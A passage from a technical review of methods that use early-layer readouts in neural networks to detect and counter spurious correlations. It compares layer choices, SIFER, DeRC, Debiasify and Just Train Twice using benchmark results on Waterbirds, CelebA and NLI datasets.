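Wang and colleagues then put a classifier on each of BERT's 12 layers. All the classifiers did about equally well on aligned pairs and worse on counterexamples, but the drop was much larger for layers 1 to 5 than for higher layers. The early-layer methods rely on this pattern. RoBERTa behaved in almost the same way. Wang and colleagues seem to have trained the classifiers together with the main network, so the drops might be somewhat different for classifiers whose gradients don't reach the main network.

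If no rule is available, someone has to look at examples. When 5% of the data are counterexamples, finding 50 of them in a random sample takes about 1,000 images. Searching an early readout's mistakes would take only 250 to 500, at the 10–20% precision that Tiwari and colleagues measured. But this search biases the comparison between layers, because the readout that supplied the mistakes gets all 50 wrong by construction, so its layer will look like the best one. A random sample avoids this bias. Drawing the mistakes from readouts at several depths reduces it but does not remove it.

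Automatic grouping is less dependable. The SpRAy tool clusters heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, so that a person can label whole clusters instead of single images. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested it on image tasks with little data and a very strong spurious correlation. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority groups were very small.

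Delzer and Bender also found that tuning becomes unreliable when the validation set has few minority examples. This affects the choice of layer, because the obvious alternative to measuring gaps is to train the full method at every candidate layer and keep the layer with the best worst-group accuracy. That takes far more compute and can still pick the wrong layer if the worst group has only a handful of validation examples.

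### What the methods chose

Tiwari and colleagues chose DEDIER's readout position by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They selected the first position for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and the second for MultiNLI. ResNet-18 has four stages, or groups of layers that work at the same image resolution. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy tended to fall as the readout moved deeper, and each of the first three stages gave better results than the fourth.

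Tiwari and colleagues take those choices as confirmation that early layers are also best outside Waterbirds. However, they searched only positions 1 to 3, so their results can show that the first position beat the third on CelebA, but not whether either would beat the final layer. DEDIER's convolutional readout for images also does some of the processing that the next stage would otherwise do, so a linear readout might work best in a slightly deeper layer.

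For BERT, Ghaddar and colleagues tried layers 2 to 5 and chose layer 3. Wang and colleagues preferred the layer with the largest gap, but avoided the lowest layers because these may lack syntactic information, which can also be spurious. They chose layer 4 for DeRC, a method that adds a low layer's representation to the top layer's during training. DeRC did well on HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS at every layer from 1 to 7, though slightly worse at layers 1 and 2. This fits their rule but is weak evidence for it, because almost any layer in that range would have worked.

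*Debiasify* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed figures. Its method clusters images by a shallow layer's representation and pulls the clusters towards the deep representation of their class. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for a ResNet-18. Two of the tasks are detecting a double chin and detecting a necklace in CelebA photographs, with gender as the spurious feature. Fitzpatrick contains clinical photographs of skin conditions, with skin tone as the spurious feature.

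| Shallow layer | Double chin | Necklace | Waterbirds | Fitzpatrick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 21.3 | 2.7 | 73.3 | 36.7 |
| Stage 1 | 78.1 | 61.8 | 85.4 | 57.8 |
| Stage 2 | 78.7 | 61.0 | 87.8 | 59.2 |
| Stage 3 | 77.6 | 59.2 | 86.4 | 58.3 |
| Stages 1, 2 and 3 | 80.6 | 62.3 | 87.4 | 60.3 |

The method raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 59 points, while the choice among single stages changed it by 1 to 3 points. Using all three stages together worked best on three of the four tasks but made training longer. Bayasi and colleagues chose the second stage as a compromise and left automatic layer selection to future work.

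The sweeps cover a narrower range than they might seem to:

| Method | Network | Positions tried | Chosen | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDIER | ResNet-18, 4 stages | 1–3, plus 4 on Waterbirds | 1 | Worst-group validation accuracy |
| DEDIER | DistilBERT, 6 layers | 1–3 | 1 or 2 | Worst-group validation accuracy |
| Ghaddar and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | 2–5 | 3 | Accuracy on out-of-distribution test sets |
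| DeRC | BERT, 12 layers | 1–7 | 4 | Gap on QQP, then a sweep |
| Debiasify | ResNet-18, 4 stages | 1–3 and combinations | 2 | Average results over datasets |

If DistilBERT's positions are its first three layers, every layer chosen for a text model lies between a sixth and a third of the way up the network. That range is a reasonable default, but it partly reflects which layers the researchers tested. Only Wang and colleagues tested past the middle of a text model, and they went just one layer beyond it.

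### Why decodability is not enough

Bayasi and colleagues support their use of shallow layers with a probing experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify an attribute such as blond hair, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier at each depth to predict gender. They trained these linear classifiers on held-out images in which gender was no longer correlated with the label. Gender was generally harder to decode at deeper layers, as were combinations of gender with another attribute, such as youth.

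This supports only half of the trade-off, because it suggests that the shallow layers carry the spurious feature but not that they lack the core one. A layer from which both gender and hair colour are easy to decode would make a poor detector, because a readout trained to predict hair colour could do so without using gender. The gap is more informative because it reflects which feature a readout trained on the class label uses.

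Decodability curves also depend on how the practitioner prepares the layer's output. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-18 produces about 200,000 numbers after the first stage and 25,000 after the fourth, so a linear classifier on the full output has eight times as many inputs at the early stage. Averaging each channel over the image leaves 64 numbers after the first stage and 512 after the fourth, which gives the later stage more inputs instead. Since both options favor some stages over others, it is sensible to prepare the output in the same way as for the final readout.

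### An argument that depth favours spurious features

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) argue in *DeNetDM* that deeper networks favour spurious features while shallower ones retain more of the core features, which seems to contradict the whole approach.

Their argument uses *rank*, roughly the number of independent directions a feature takes up in a representation. A simple feature such as colour has a lower rank than a complex one such as the shape of a digit. By their first theorem, aligned examples have a lower rank than counterexamples when the core feature is distributed in the same way in both sets. For instance, if every aligned picture of a "3" is red, colour adds no variation among them, whereas the counterexamples come in many colours.

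The second theorem concerns features that predict the label equally well. It limits the probability that gradient training carries feature i through to depth d:

πᵢ(d) = O(ρ(d) · rᵢ⁻ᵈ)

Here rᵢ is the rank of the feature, and ρ(d) is the effective rank of the representation at depth d, a measure of how many directions it uses. For a simpler feature of rank 2 and a more complex one of rank 3, the factor rᵢ⁻ᵈ at depth 3 is 1/8 and 1/27, a ratio of 3.4. At depth 5, the factors are 1/32 and 1/243, a ratio of 7.6. The limit therefore tightens faster for the complex feature as depth increases. Since the formula gives only an upper limit on each probability, these ratios suggest a preference for the simpler feature but do not measure it.

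Intuitively, a layer may have too few dimensions to represent every useful feature. Suppose a spurious feature needs 10 dimensions and a core feature needs 15. A representation with 30 usable dimensions has room for both. If training leaves a deeper representation with only 10, it has room for only the spurious feature. Because either feature is enough to predict the label, the training loss doesn't favor the core feature.

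Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. They compared fully connected networks with three, four and five layers. Before training, both digit and colour were less decodable in the deeper networks, and the drop was larger for the digit. Early in training, colour became much more decodable at every depth, and the digit became more decodable in the three-layer network than in the five-layer one.

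Their method trains a deep and a shallow network side by side and adds their representations before a shared classifier. The deep network comes to specialise in the spurious feature, which pushes the shallow one towards the core feature. The shallow network then helps to teach a full-sized one. On face photographs where age goes with gender, accuracy on counterexamples rose from 56.7% with standard training to 75.7%. (One sentence in the paper's review of earlier work reverses the roles of the two networks, which may confuse readers.)

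### Is the conflict real?

There is little real conflict, because the experiments compare separately trained networks of different depths, whereas an early readout uses one layer of a deep network. A three-layer network has to produce its answer in three layers, so training makes those layers compute whatever shape information it needs. The third layer of an 18-layer network doesn't have to compute that information, because 15 more layers follow it. It can pass on edges, colours and textures, which later layers combine to recognise a bird. A small readout attached to the third layer has to make its prediction from those uncombined features.

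Shallow networks also rely on spurious features, though less than deep ones. Corrupted CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in which the type of image noise usually matches the class, and 1% of the training images were counterexamples. After the first phase of training, which produces the shallow network, accuracy was 72.4% on aligned examples and 37.4% on counterexamples. This 35-point gap would be large enough for an early readout to be useful.

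The second theorem could still matter within one network, because its notation covers the depth of a layer as well as a whole network. Read that way, it implies that later layers drop the core feature, so the final layer's mistakes might be the most informative. But the theorem requires the two features to predict the label equally well. On Waterbirds, the background predicts the label correctly only 95% of the time, and Tiwari and colleagues found much higher recall in early layers than in the final one. When there are very few counterexamples, the condition nearly holds, which is a reason to include the final layer in the comparison instead of assuming that an earlier one is better.

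### Where training adds the spurious feature and loses the core one

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* examines the layers of a single network directly, by measuring how much each part contributes to mistakes on clean test data. The researchers train one network on clean data, in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label, and another on *skewed* data, in which it does. They then build hybrids with some blocks of layers from one network and the rest trained on the other kind of data. Two quantities describe a set of blocks K:

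encoding by K = error with every block skewed − error with K clean and the rest skewed

forgetting by K = error with K skewed and the rest clean − error with every block clean

Encoding is the error that disappears when layer K trains on clean data while the layers around it train on skewed data. Forgetting is the error that remains when K trains on skewed data while all the other layers train on clean data.

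The researchers train the original network and the hybrid in parallel. At each step, both receive a batch of the same images, clean for one and skewed for the other, and the hybrid then copies the shared blocks from the original. Every block gets the same amount of training with the same settings, so only the data differ. Freezing part of a finished network and retraining the rest would introduce another difference, because a layer that adapts to finished features learns differently from one that develops alongside them.

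The spurious features in the experiments are a handwritten digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. The networks are ResNet-18, VGG-11 (an older convolutional network), ConvNeXt-T (a modern one) and DeiT-Ti (a small vision transformer). The researchers divide each network into six blocks, where block 0 is the first convolutional layer and block 5 is the final linear layer. In ResNet-18, blocks 1 to 4 are the four stages.

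For a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned on Waterbirds, the error on clean test data was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The skew therefore cost 16.1 points. The next table adds up the contributions from the input upwards, as shares of that cost:

| Blocks included | Encoding | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 0–1 | 18.4% | 1.7% |
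| 0–2 | 37.3% | 2.2% |
| 0–3 | 64.5% | 4.7% |
| 0–4 | 99.9% | 33.3% |
| 0–5 | 100% | 100% |

Training blocks 0 to 3 on clean images and the last two blocks on skewed ones would thus remove about 10 of the 16 points. With the data swapped, less than one point remains. Almost everything the network needs to recognise the bird is still available after block 3, and most of the information loss happens in the final linear layer. Across all four networks and all three datasets, the last two blocks accounted for 92–99% of the forgetting, and the final layer alone for 67–88%.

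The paper's summary is that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forget the core one. "Shallow" is a relative term, though. These are the blocks that contributed most to encoding in the fine-tuned networks, with their shares:

| Network | CIFAR-10 with digit | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | block 1 (40.3%) | block 2 (30.3%) | block 4 (58.9%) |
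| ResNet-18 | block 3 (45.6%) | block 4 (35.4%) | block 4 (64.5%) |
| VGG-11 | block 3 (72.3%) | block 3 (51.6%) | block 4 (60.0%) |
| ConvNeXt-T | block 3 (67.6%) | block 3 (62.4%) | block 4 (59.4%) |

Only the transformer has a peak in the first half of the network. On CelebA, the peak is always in the last block before the final layer, perhaps because recognising gender takes more processing than detecting a digit in a fixed corner.

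DEDIER works best on Waterbirds with a readout after the first stage, even though encoding has barely begun there. Encoding measures what skewed training adds to a block compared with clean training. A pre-trained network's first layers respond to colour and texture whichever data the network is trained on next, so a readout can find water there even though skewed training has changed those layers little. Similarly, low forgetting at a layer means that several later blocks could still recover the core feature from it, but a small readout may be unable to. Neither encoding nor forgetting therefore replaces the gap as a way to choose a readout's position.

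### No single block is responsible

The researchers also changed one block at a time. No block accounted for the whole effect, and the blocks' separate shares didn't sum to 100%. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the six blocks' shares of encoding totaled well over 100%, while their shares of forgetting totaled about 11%. On CelebA, keeping one block clean usually made little difference, presumably because the rest of the network could still use gender. In VGG-11, keeping block 4 clean even raised the error from 21.3% to 32.5%. The researchers suggest that this block was poorly suited to gender, so the skewed blocks around it mixed gender into the core features and damaged them.

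The best place to intervene therefore depends on the case. Across the fine-tuned networks, the dataset explained 46% of the variation in where encoding took place, and the architecture explained 26%. These two factors and their interaction together explained 84% according to the results section and 87% according to the introduction. How often the spurious feature matched the label explained less than 1%. For forgetting, the optimiser explained the most variation (34%), followed by how often the feature matched the label (21%).

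A layer chosen for a pre-trained network may be wrong for the same architecture trained from scratch. In DeiT-Ti on CIFAR-10, block 0 contributed 1% of the encoding after fine-tuning, but 24% when the network was trained from scratch. In VGG-11 on the same data, training from scratch instead moved the peak later, from block 3 to block 4.

In a further test, the researchers changed the learning rate of one or two blocks, or froze all blocks but one, and checked whether encoding and forgetting predicted how much each change would help. Both measures were significant predictors, and the regressions explained 32% to 54% of the variation. For changes in weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the regressions explained at most 7%. The researchers conclude that layer-wise remedies should be specific to the dataset and architecture. This conclusion probably extends to early readouts, which they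 didn't test.

The experiments are of limited direct use because the method needs a clean version of the training data, and anyone who has one could simply train on it. The extreme skew behind the tables above is another limitation. The researchers replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with aligned ones, which on a two-class task leaves roughly one counterexample in 256 images, compared with one in 20 in the usual Waterbirds training set.

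### Background sounds at every depth

In audio, the spurious feature can be just as usable in late layers as in early ones. For *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) made 16,378 clips by mixing a foreground sound, such as coughing, with an unrelated background, such as a vacuum cleaner. A classifier receives one or five labelled clips of each class and must classify new ones. Some tests keep each class's backgrounds the same, while others change them, sometimes to backgrounds that went with a different class. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of test plays the same role as the gap between aligned examples and counterexamples.

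They measured this difference after each of the first three stages of two networks, using four simple classifiers. Averaged over the classifiers, it was:

| Network and labelled clips per class | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64F, five clips | 6.3 points | 7.8 points | 7.8 points |
| ResNet12, five clips | 6.5 points | 6.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Conv64F, one clip | 6.4 points | 6.9 points | 7.2 points |
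| ResNet12, one clip | 1.5 points | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |

The networks carry usable information about the background from the first stage on. Abu Ayoub and colleagues write that the differences for ResNet12 grow in deeper layers. The averages over the first three stages hardly support this, and for one of the four classifiers the difference shrank from 6.6 to 5.8 points. The difference was larger at the network's final output, about 10 points.

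On these figures, an early layer has no advantage as a detector. The core feature becomes easier to use with depth. With ResNet12 and five clips, one classifier's accuracy on changed backgrounds rose from 40.6% after the first stage to 53.2% after the third, but the difference in accuracy between matched and changed backgrounds remained. This is probably because the classifier's few labelled clips give it little evidence against relying on the background, whereas a readout on Waterbirds trains on 240 counterexamples and can learn from them once the layer represents the bird well enough.

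The type of classifier mattered at least as much as the stage. With five clips per class, changing the classifier on Conv64F's third-stage representations made a difference of 5.5 to 10.4 points. Comparing a linear readout at one layer with a larger readout at another would therefore be a poor way to judge the layers.

### A procedure for picking a layer

The following procedure combines the gap with what the sweeps suggest, and it takes less compute than a full search. Fixing the readout's position in advance would have cut DEDIER's 720 combinations of settings to 240.

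1. **Fix the readout first.** Choose its size, its input format and its training time, and keep them the same at every layer.
2. **Attach readouts at four to six depths.** Spread them evenly and include the final layer. With blocked gradients they don't affect the network or each other, so they can all train in the same run.
3. **Collect held-out counterexamples.** Aim for at least 50 in each class, found by a rule or in a random sample. If the spurious feature is known, editing images or sentences can supply more.
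4. **Calculate the gap within each class and average it.** Leave out any layer whose readout does little better on aligned examples than guessing.
5. **Treat close results as ties.** Among layers whose gaps differ by less than the sampling error, prefer the one with fewer false flags if wrong labels are a concern, and otherwise the one with higher recall.
6. **Test the neighbours if the data allow it.** Train the full method at the chosen layer and at one on either side, and compare worst-group accuracy. Skip this step if the worst group has only a few dozen validation examples, because the differences are likely to be smaller than the noise.
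7. **Measure again when the set-up changes.** A new dataset, architecture or form of pre-training can move the best layer. So can longer training, so it is worth repeating the measurement after a few epochs.

Without counterexamples, the practitioner has to rely on defaults. Reasonable starting points are a layer between a quarter and a third of the way up a text model, or the end of the first or second stage of a ResNet. If the spurious feature is unknown, readouts at several depths are safer than a single readout, because some features, like the small squares that Boland and colleagues added to X-rays, show up clearly only in later layers.

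## Changing the features when the data lack counterexamples

Choosing a good layer doesn't help if the training data contain no counterexamples, because there is then nothing to give extra weight to. Some methods instead use an early layer to change what the network represents. Of the three described below, only the feature sieve has results on training data with no counterexamples.

### Why weighting needs counterexamples

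Weighting methods minimise a sum of this form:

L = Σ wᵢ · ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with every wᵢ > 0

Suppose every waterbird in the training set is over water and every landbird is on land. A network that uses only the background can bring every loss ℓ close to zero, so the weighted sum of the losses is close to zero for any weights. The same is true of a network that uses only the bird, so no set of positive weights favours it over the network that uses the background.

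In a toy model of training, each image is described by two numbers, ±2 for the background and ±1 for the bird, where plus means water or waterbird. A linear model multiplies the first number by a and the second by b, adds them, and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. Every aligned image moves (a, b) in the direction (2, 1). Loss weights change the length of each step but not its direction, so if a and b start at zero, a is always twice b. A waterbird on land, with the numbers (−2, 1), then gets a negative total and the wrong label.

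Each counterexample moves (a, b) in the direction (−2, 1) instead. With 95 aligned images and 5 counterexamples, the first step without weights is proportional to (180, 100). Multiplying the loss on the counterexamples by 20 changes the direction to (−10, 195), so the model depends almost entirely on the bird.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls the case where whole groups are missing from the training data *perfect spurious correlation*. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the correct rule as "fundamentally underspecified" in this case. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and uses a number γ to measure how much the spurious feature's behavior differs between them. If γ is zero,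 even unlimited data may not identify the features that remain predictive in every environment. If γ is positive and the differences are varied enough, those features can be recovered, and in one setting the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ². Doubling γ then cuts that number to a quarter, so data from a few very different hospitals can be more useful than data from many similar ones.

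Weights can also fail when there are plenty of counterexamples, because their effect fades during long training. For linear classifiers, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that a broad class of weighting methods eventually reaches the same solution as standard training. Training approaches that solution very slowly, as *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) points out, so stopping early can preserve the effect of the weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that weights also keep their effect under losses that shrink more slowly than the usual ones. Neither stopping early nor changing the loss adds counterexamples that the data lack.

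When two features fit the training labels equally well, the network tends to use the easier one. Murali and colleagues found that a perfectly correlated spurious feature did little harm if it was harder to learn than the core feature. This suggests that making the spurious feature harder to use could also help. In the toy model, shrinking the background number from 2 to 0.1 changes the direction of every step to (0.1, 1), and the model then correctly classifies a waterbird on land, even though the training data contain no such example.

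### The feature sieve

SIFER, the feature sieve of Tiwari and Shenoy, tries to do this inside a network. It alternates between two steps:

1. **Identify.** Train the main network on the labels as usual, together with an early readout whose gradient doesn't reach the main network.
2. **Erase.** Freeze the readout and the layers above it. Change only the layers below, so that the readout's prediction moves towards equal probabilities for all classes.

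The erasing step minimises a *forgetting loss*, the cross-entropy between the readout's output and a uniform distribution over the n classes:

L_f = −(1/n) · Σ log p_c, summed over all classes c

With two classes, the forgetting loss is 1.52 when a readout gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and it reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5. The formula doesn't include the true label, so a confident correct prediction has the same loss as an equally confident mistake, and the method therefore doesn't need counterexamples.

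An erasing step runs once every 10 to 90 batches. The practitioner has to choose this interval and the readout's size and position, which together give 243 combinations, and then set the strength of each loss. Tiwari and Shenoy chose forgetting weights between 3 and 75 for different datasets, so there is no obvious default.

They tested the sieve, SIFER, on images like those Shah and colleagues used, which join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Under standard training, a linear classifier could partly decode the photograph's class from the earlier layers, but less well from the later ones. SIFER made the digit harder to decode from the early layers and the photograph's class easier to decode from the later ones.

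Better decodability didn't improve predictions much. The table shows accuracy after randomising one of the two features in the test images. It includes results for a second dataset, in which the digit 0 is red and the digit 1 is green. The settings were chosen using a validation set in which the unwanted feature was randomised.

| Images and wanted feature | Easier feature randomised: standard | SIFER | Harder feature randomised: standard | SIFER |
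|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, digit wanted | 57.0% | 99.5% | 92.2% | 58.1% |
| Coloured digits, colour wanted | 49.2% | 52.4% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Digit and photograph, photograph wanted | 58.1% | 62.4% | 100% | 48.9% |
| Digit and photograph, digit wanted | 49.2% | 47.2% | 100% | 99.8% |

On the coloured digits, SIFER made the network rely almost entirely on shape instead of colour. On the joined images, it stopped the network from using the digit, but the network then classified only 62.4% of the photographs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Much higher accuracy is possible, since Shah and colleagues reached 95.4% from photographs alone. Erasing an easy feature lets a network learn a harder one but doesn't ensure that it learns it well.

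### A real dataset with no counterexamples

BAR (Biased Activity Recognition) contains photographs of six human activities. In the training set, each activity appears with a characteristic background, such as rocks for climbing, while the test set has other backgrounds, such as ice. Tiwari and Shenoy list no counterexamples in the training data. They compare SIFER with methods including LfF and LWBC, which give extra weight to apparent counterexamples. They tuned SIFER once on held-out training images and once on a fifth of the test images.

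| Method | Tuned on training-like images | Tuned on test-like images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35.3% | 51.9% |
| LfF | 48.2% | 63.0% |
| Standard training after self-supervised pre-training | 60.9% | not given |
| LWBC | 62.0% | not given |
| SIFER | 65.8% | 72.1% |

(The text of the paper prints 72.8% for the last figure, apparently a slip for the table's 72.08%.)

The gain of 30 points over standard training probably overstates the sieve's effect. SIFER starts from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the 35.3% may come from a network without that pre-training. The two figures for standard training differ by 16.5 points, which is a large difference to come from changing only the validation set. A network pre-trained without labels and then trained in the standard way comes within 5 points of SIFER, and this smaller gap is probably a better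 estimate of the sieve's contribution when no test-like images are available.

The scores for LfF and LWBC are compatible with the argument that weighting needs counterexamples. Tiwari and Shenoy note that methods of this kind typically add about 1% of counterexamples from the test set to the training data. Real backgrounds also vary, so a dataset that lacks counterexamples by its official categories can still contain images that weaken the correlation, such as climbing photographs in which little rock is visible. Weighting could favour those images.

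SIFER also did well on NICO, where the test set shows animals in settings absent from training. It scored 86.2%, compared with 75.9% for standard training.

### When the easy feature is the right one

The forgetting loss penalises any feature that lets the readout predict the label, including a valid one. Tiwari and Shenoy protect against this by including "no forgetting" among the settings they search, so the chosen network should do at least as well as standard training on the validation set. But if the background also predicts the activity in the validation set, validation accuracy can't show whether the sieve has removed the background or something useful. On the coloured digits, the same method kept the shape or the colour depending on which one gave higher validation accuracy. Someone without counterexamples for training should therefore still try to collect some for validation.

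Removing a spurious feature can also do harm. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows that this can happen even when the core features completely determine the label. Suppose a linear model has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and a spurious feature s that always equals z₁ + z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and a target of 2. If training picks the smallest parameters that fit, the model without s learns 2z₁, while the model with s learns z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + z₂. The training example is consistent with both 2z₁ + 2z₂ and 2z₁ − 2z₂. If the true rule is 2z₁ + 2z₂, removing s makes predictions worse whenever z₂ isn't zero. If it is 2z₁ − 2z₂, removing s makes them better.

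Results on photographs are similarly mixed. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) found that spurious features caused mistakes in some classes but corrected mistakes from the core features in others, and warned against removing them completely. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, networks whose early blocks had been trained on clean data made more errors on data where the spurious correlation still held. These errors matter if a product will mostly be used on such data.

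A different safeguard is to identify spurious features by something other than their simplicity. Li, Liu and Ren (*Let Samples Speak*, 2025) observe that examples influenced by spurious features tend to be scattered in the learned feature space. They use this scatter to identify the spurious features, then learn a transformation that removes them.

### Letting a low layer carry the spurious feature

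DeRC, the method of Wang and colleagues, takes almost the opposite approach to the sieve. It encourages a low layer of BERT to hold the spurious feature, so that the top layer has less reason to learn it. A classifier on layer 4 trains on the labels, and its gradient does reach the layers below. During training, the top classifier receives the sum of the two layers' representations:

training: p = softmax(W(h_low + h_top) + b)

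test: p = softmax(W · h_top + b)

Here h_low and h_top are the sentence representations at layer 4 and at the top, and W and b are the top classifier's parameters. The total loss is the sum of the two classifiers' losses. The added connection blocks gradients, so the top classifier's loss can't change the low layer through it. The connection is removed at test time, so the prediction depends on the top layer alone.

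The sum has much the same effect as a loss weight. W(h_low + h_top) equals W·h_low + W·h_top, so the low layer adds to each label's score. Suppose that for a pair of questions from QQP, the low layer scores the correct label 3 points above the wrong one, and the top layer hasn't learned anything yet. The probability of the correct label is already 95%, and the remaining error of 5% gives the top layer little to learn from. If the low layer instead scores the wrong label 3 points higher, the error is 95%, so this counterexample affects the top layer about 20 times as strongly.

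Wang and colleagues compared DeRC with a variant called DePoE, which uses the low layer's output probabilities in place of its representation. DePoE multiplies them by the main model's probabilities during training, a technique called *product of experts*. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary validation data, then on the hard test set:

| Method | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric | QQP / PAWS |
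|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 84.5 / 62.3 | 85.9 / 64.4 | 91.0 / 33.5 |
| DePoE | 83.6 / 62.6 | 78.0 / 68.0 | 79.7 / 59.2 |
| DeRC | 82.8 / 72.6 | 88.1 / 71.9 | 88.4 / 59.8 |

DeRC raised accuracy by 10 points on HANS and 26 on PAWS, but lost about 2 to 3 points on ordinary MNLI and QQP data. On PAWS it beat the method of Ghaddar and colleagues, which combines loss weights with noise in a low layer, by 13 points. DePoE did almost as well as DeRC on PAWS but hardly improved on HANS, and it lost 11 points on ordinary QQP data.

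It is unclear why DeRC and DePoE differ so much. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding scores, so both methods reduce the top layer's error on a given example in a similar way. One difference is that DeRC's top classifier applies its own parameters to the low-layer representation, while DePoE uses the early readout's prediction. With RoBERTa in place of BERT, DeRC's lead on HANS shrank from 10 points to 2.9 (78.1% against 75.2%), so the large gap may be partly specific to BERT.

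DeRC can also discard useful features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the low layer holds some, which the top layer is then less likely to learn. When they mixed the low layer's representation back in at test time, accuracy rose slightly on ordinary MNLI data but fell considerably on counterexamples, so they left this step out.

All three training sets contain counterexamples, and DeRC probably needs them. In the toy model, adding a fixed score to each aligned image would change the length of its step but leave the direction at (2, 1).

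### Pulling clusters together

Debiasify, by Bayasi and colleagues, doesn't erase the early features or leave them in place. It tries to make the shallow layers of an image network resemble the deep ones:

1. Attach a second classifier after the second of ResNet-18's four stages, and train both classifiers on the labels for a few epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the images by their shallow representations. In a hair-colour task, one cluster might contain mostly men and another mostly women.
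3. Continue training with an extra loss that pulls every shallow cluster towards the deep representation of its whole class.

The extra loss is

L_match = Σ D²(P_y, P_k,y), summed over classes y and their clusters k

P_y is the distribution of deep representations in class y, and P_k,y is the distribution of shallow representations in one of its clusters. D is the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If the clusters for men and women both match the class as a whole, gender no longer separates them. Another term makes the two classifiers' outputs agree. The authors call this self-distillation because knowledge passes from a deep layer to a shallow one in the same network.

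The table gives worst-group accuracy. "No matching" leaves out the extra loss, and "true groups" replaces the clusters with groups based on labels for the spurious feature.

| Task | Standard | Group DRO | No matching | Debiasify | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double chin (CelebA) | 21.3% | 72.9% | 69.9% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| Necklace (CelebA) | 2.7% | 24.3% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.9% |
| Waterbirds | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
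| Fitzpatrick | 36.7% | 56.1% | 46.5% | 59.2% | 54.6% |

Debiasify beat Group DRO on all four tasks without using group labels in training, and its clusters worked about as well as the true groups. But matching the clusters accounts for only part of the gain over standard training. On the double-chin task, Debiasify without matching had worst-group accuracy 48.6 points above standard training, and matching added another 8.8. The rest of the gain may come from the second classifier, the agreement term or differences in tuning, which the experiments don't separate.

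At least one of the other results must be wrong. For brown hair, Bayasi and colleagues report 88.1% on the worst group but an average of 86.2% over groups, and the worst group can't score above the average.

Debiasify's training data also contain counterexamples (5% in Waterbirds), and its mechanism seems to require them. If every landbird were on land, no cluster of landbirds would have a water background. Pulling the clusters together might remove the difference between bamboo forest and broadleaf forest, but a land background would still distinguish landbirds from waterbirds.

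### Weighting examples or changing features

The choice of method therefore depends mainly on the number of counterexamples. If they make up a few percent of the data and the early readout misclassifies most of them, weighting is the better first choice. It is simpler to add to an existing training run, and the network can still use an early feature that is valid.

Weighting becomes riskier as counterexamples get rarer. With 10 of them among 5,000 images, giving them half the total weight means multiplying each one's loss by 499, and the network may memorise those ten images. DeRC for text and Debiasify for images are worth trying here, although neither has a published test with counterexamples that rare. DeRC's implicit weights could also lead to memorisation.

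If the data contain no counterexamples, the practitioner can either use the sieve or collect more information. One warning sign of this situation is an early readout that makes almost no mistakes on a task that should be hard. SIFER is a reasonable choice if the practitioner has good reason to think the spurious feature is the easier one to learn, and preferably also has a small validation set in which that feature does not predict the label. If the spurious feature is known and easy to edit, it is more direct to make counterexamples by changing backgrounds or rewording sentences, which also makes weighting possible again.

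Unlabelled data from the place where the model will be used can also help. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several classifiers that all fit the training labels but differ on the new data, then uses a few new labels to pick one. ACE, Daniels and colleagues' method, makes its classifiers disagree more confidently on the new examples where they already disagree most. It requires an estimate of how often the features conflict in the new data, and does poorly if that estimate is too high. The classifiers may also disagree about something irrelevant.

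These methods make less use of labelled counterexamples. On the usual Waterbirds training set, ACE reached 70.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 51.1% for standard training and about 90% for DEDIER and POTER. The comparison is uneven because DEDIER and POTER used group labels, but for a practitioner who has labelled counterexamples, weighting them is probably a better starting point.

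## How this differs from finding mistakes first and retraining afterwards

With early readouts, practitioners find suspect examples using predictions from an early layer of the network. In most other methods, they train a model briefly, treat its mistakes as the suspect examples, and then train again. In newer versions, the second stage refits only the last layer. These two-stage methods have been tested for longer on the same benchmarks, and they often need much less compute when a model is already trained.

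### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues proposed the standard example, Just Train Twice (JTT):

1. Train a network in the standard way for T epochs.
2. List every training example that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on all the data, multiplying the loss on the listed examples by a constant.

In practice, each listed example is repeated in the training set instead of having its loss multiplied. With a multiplier of 1, the second network gets standard training.

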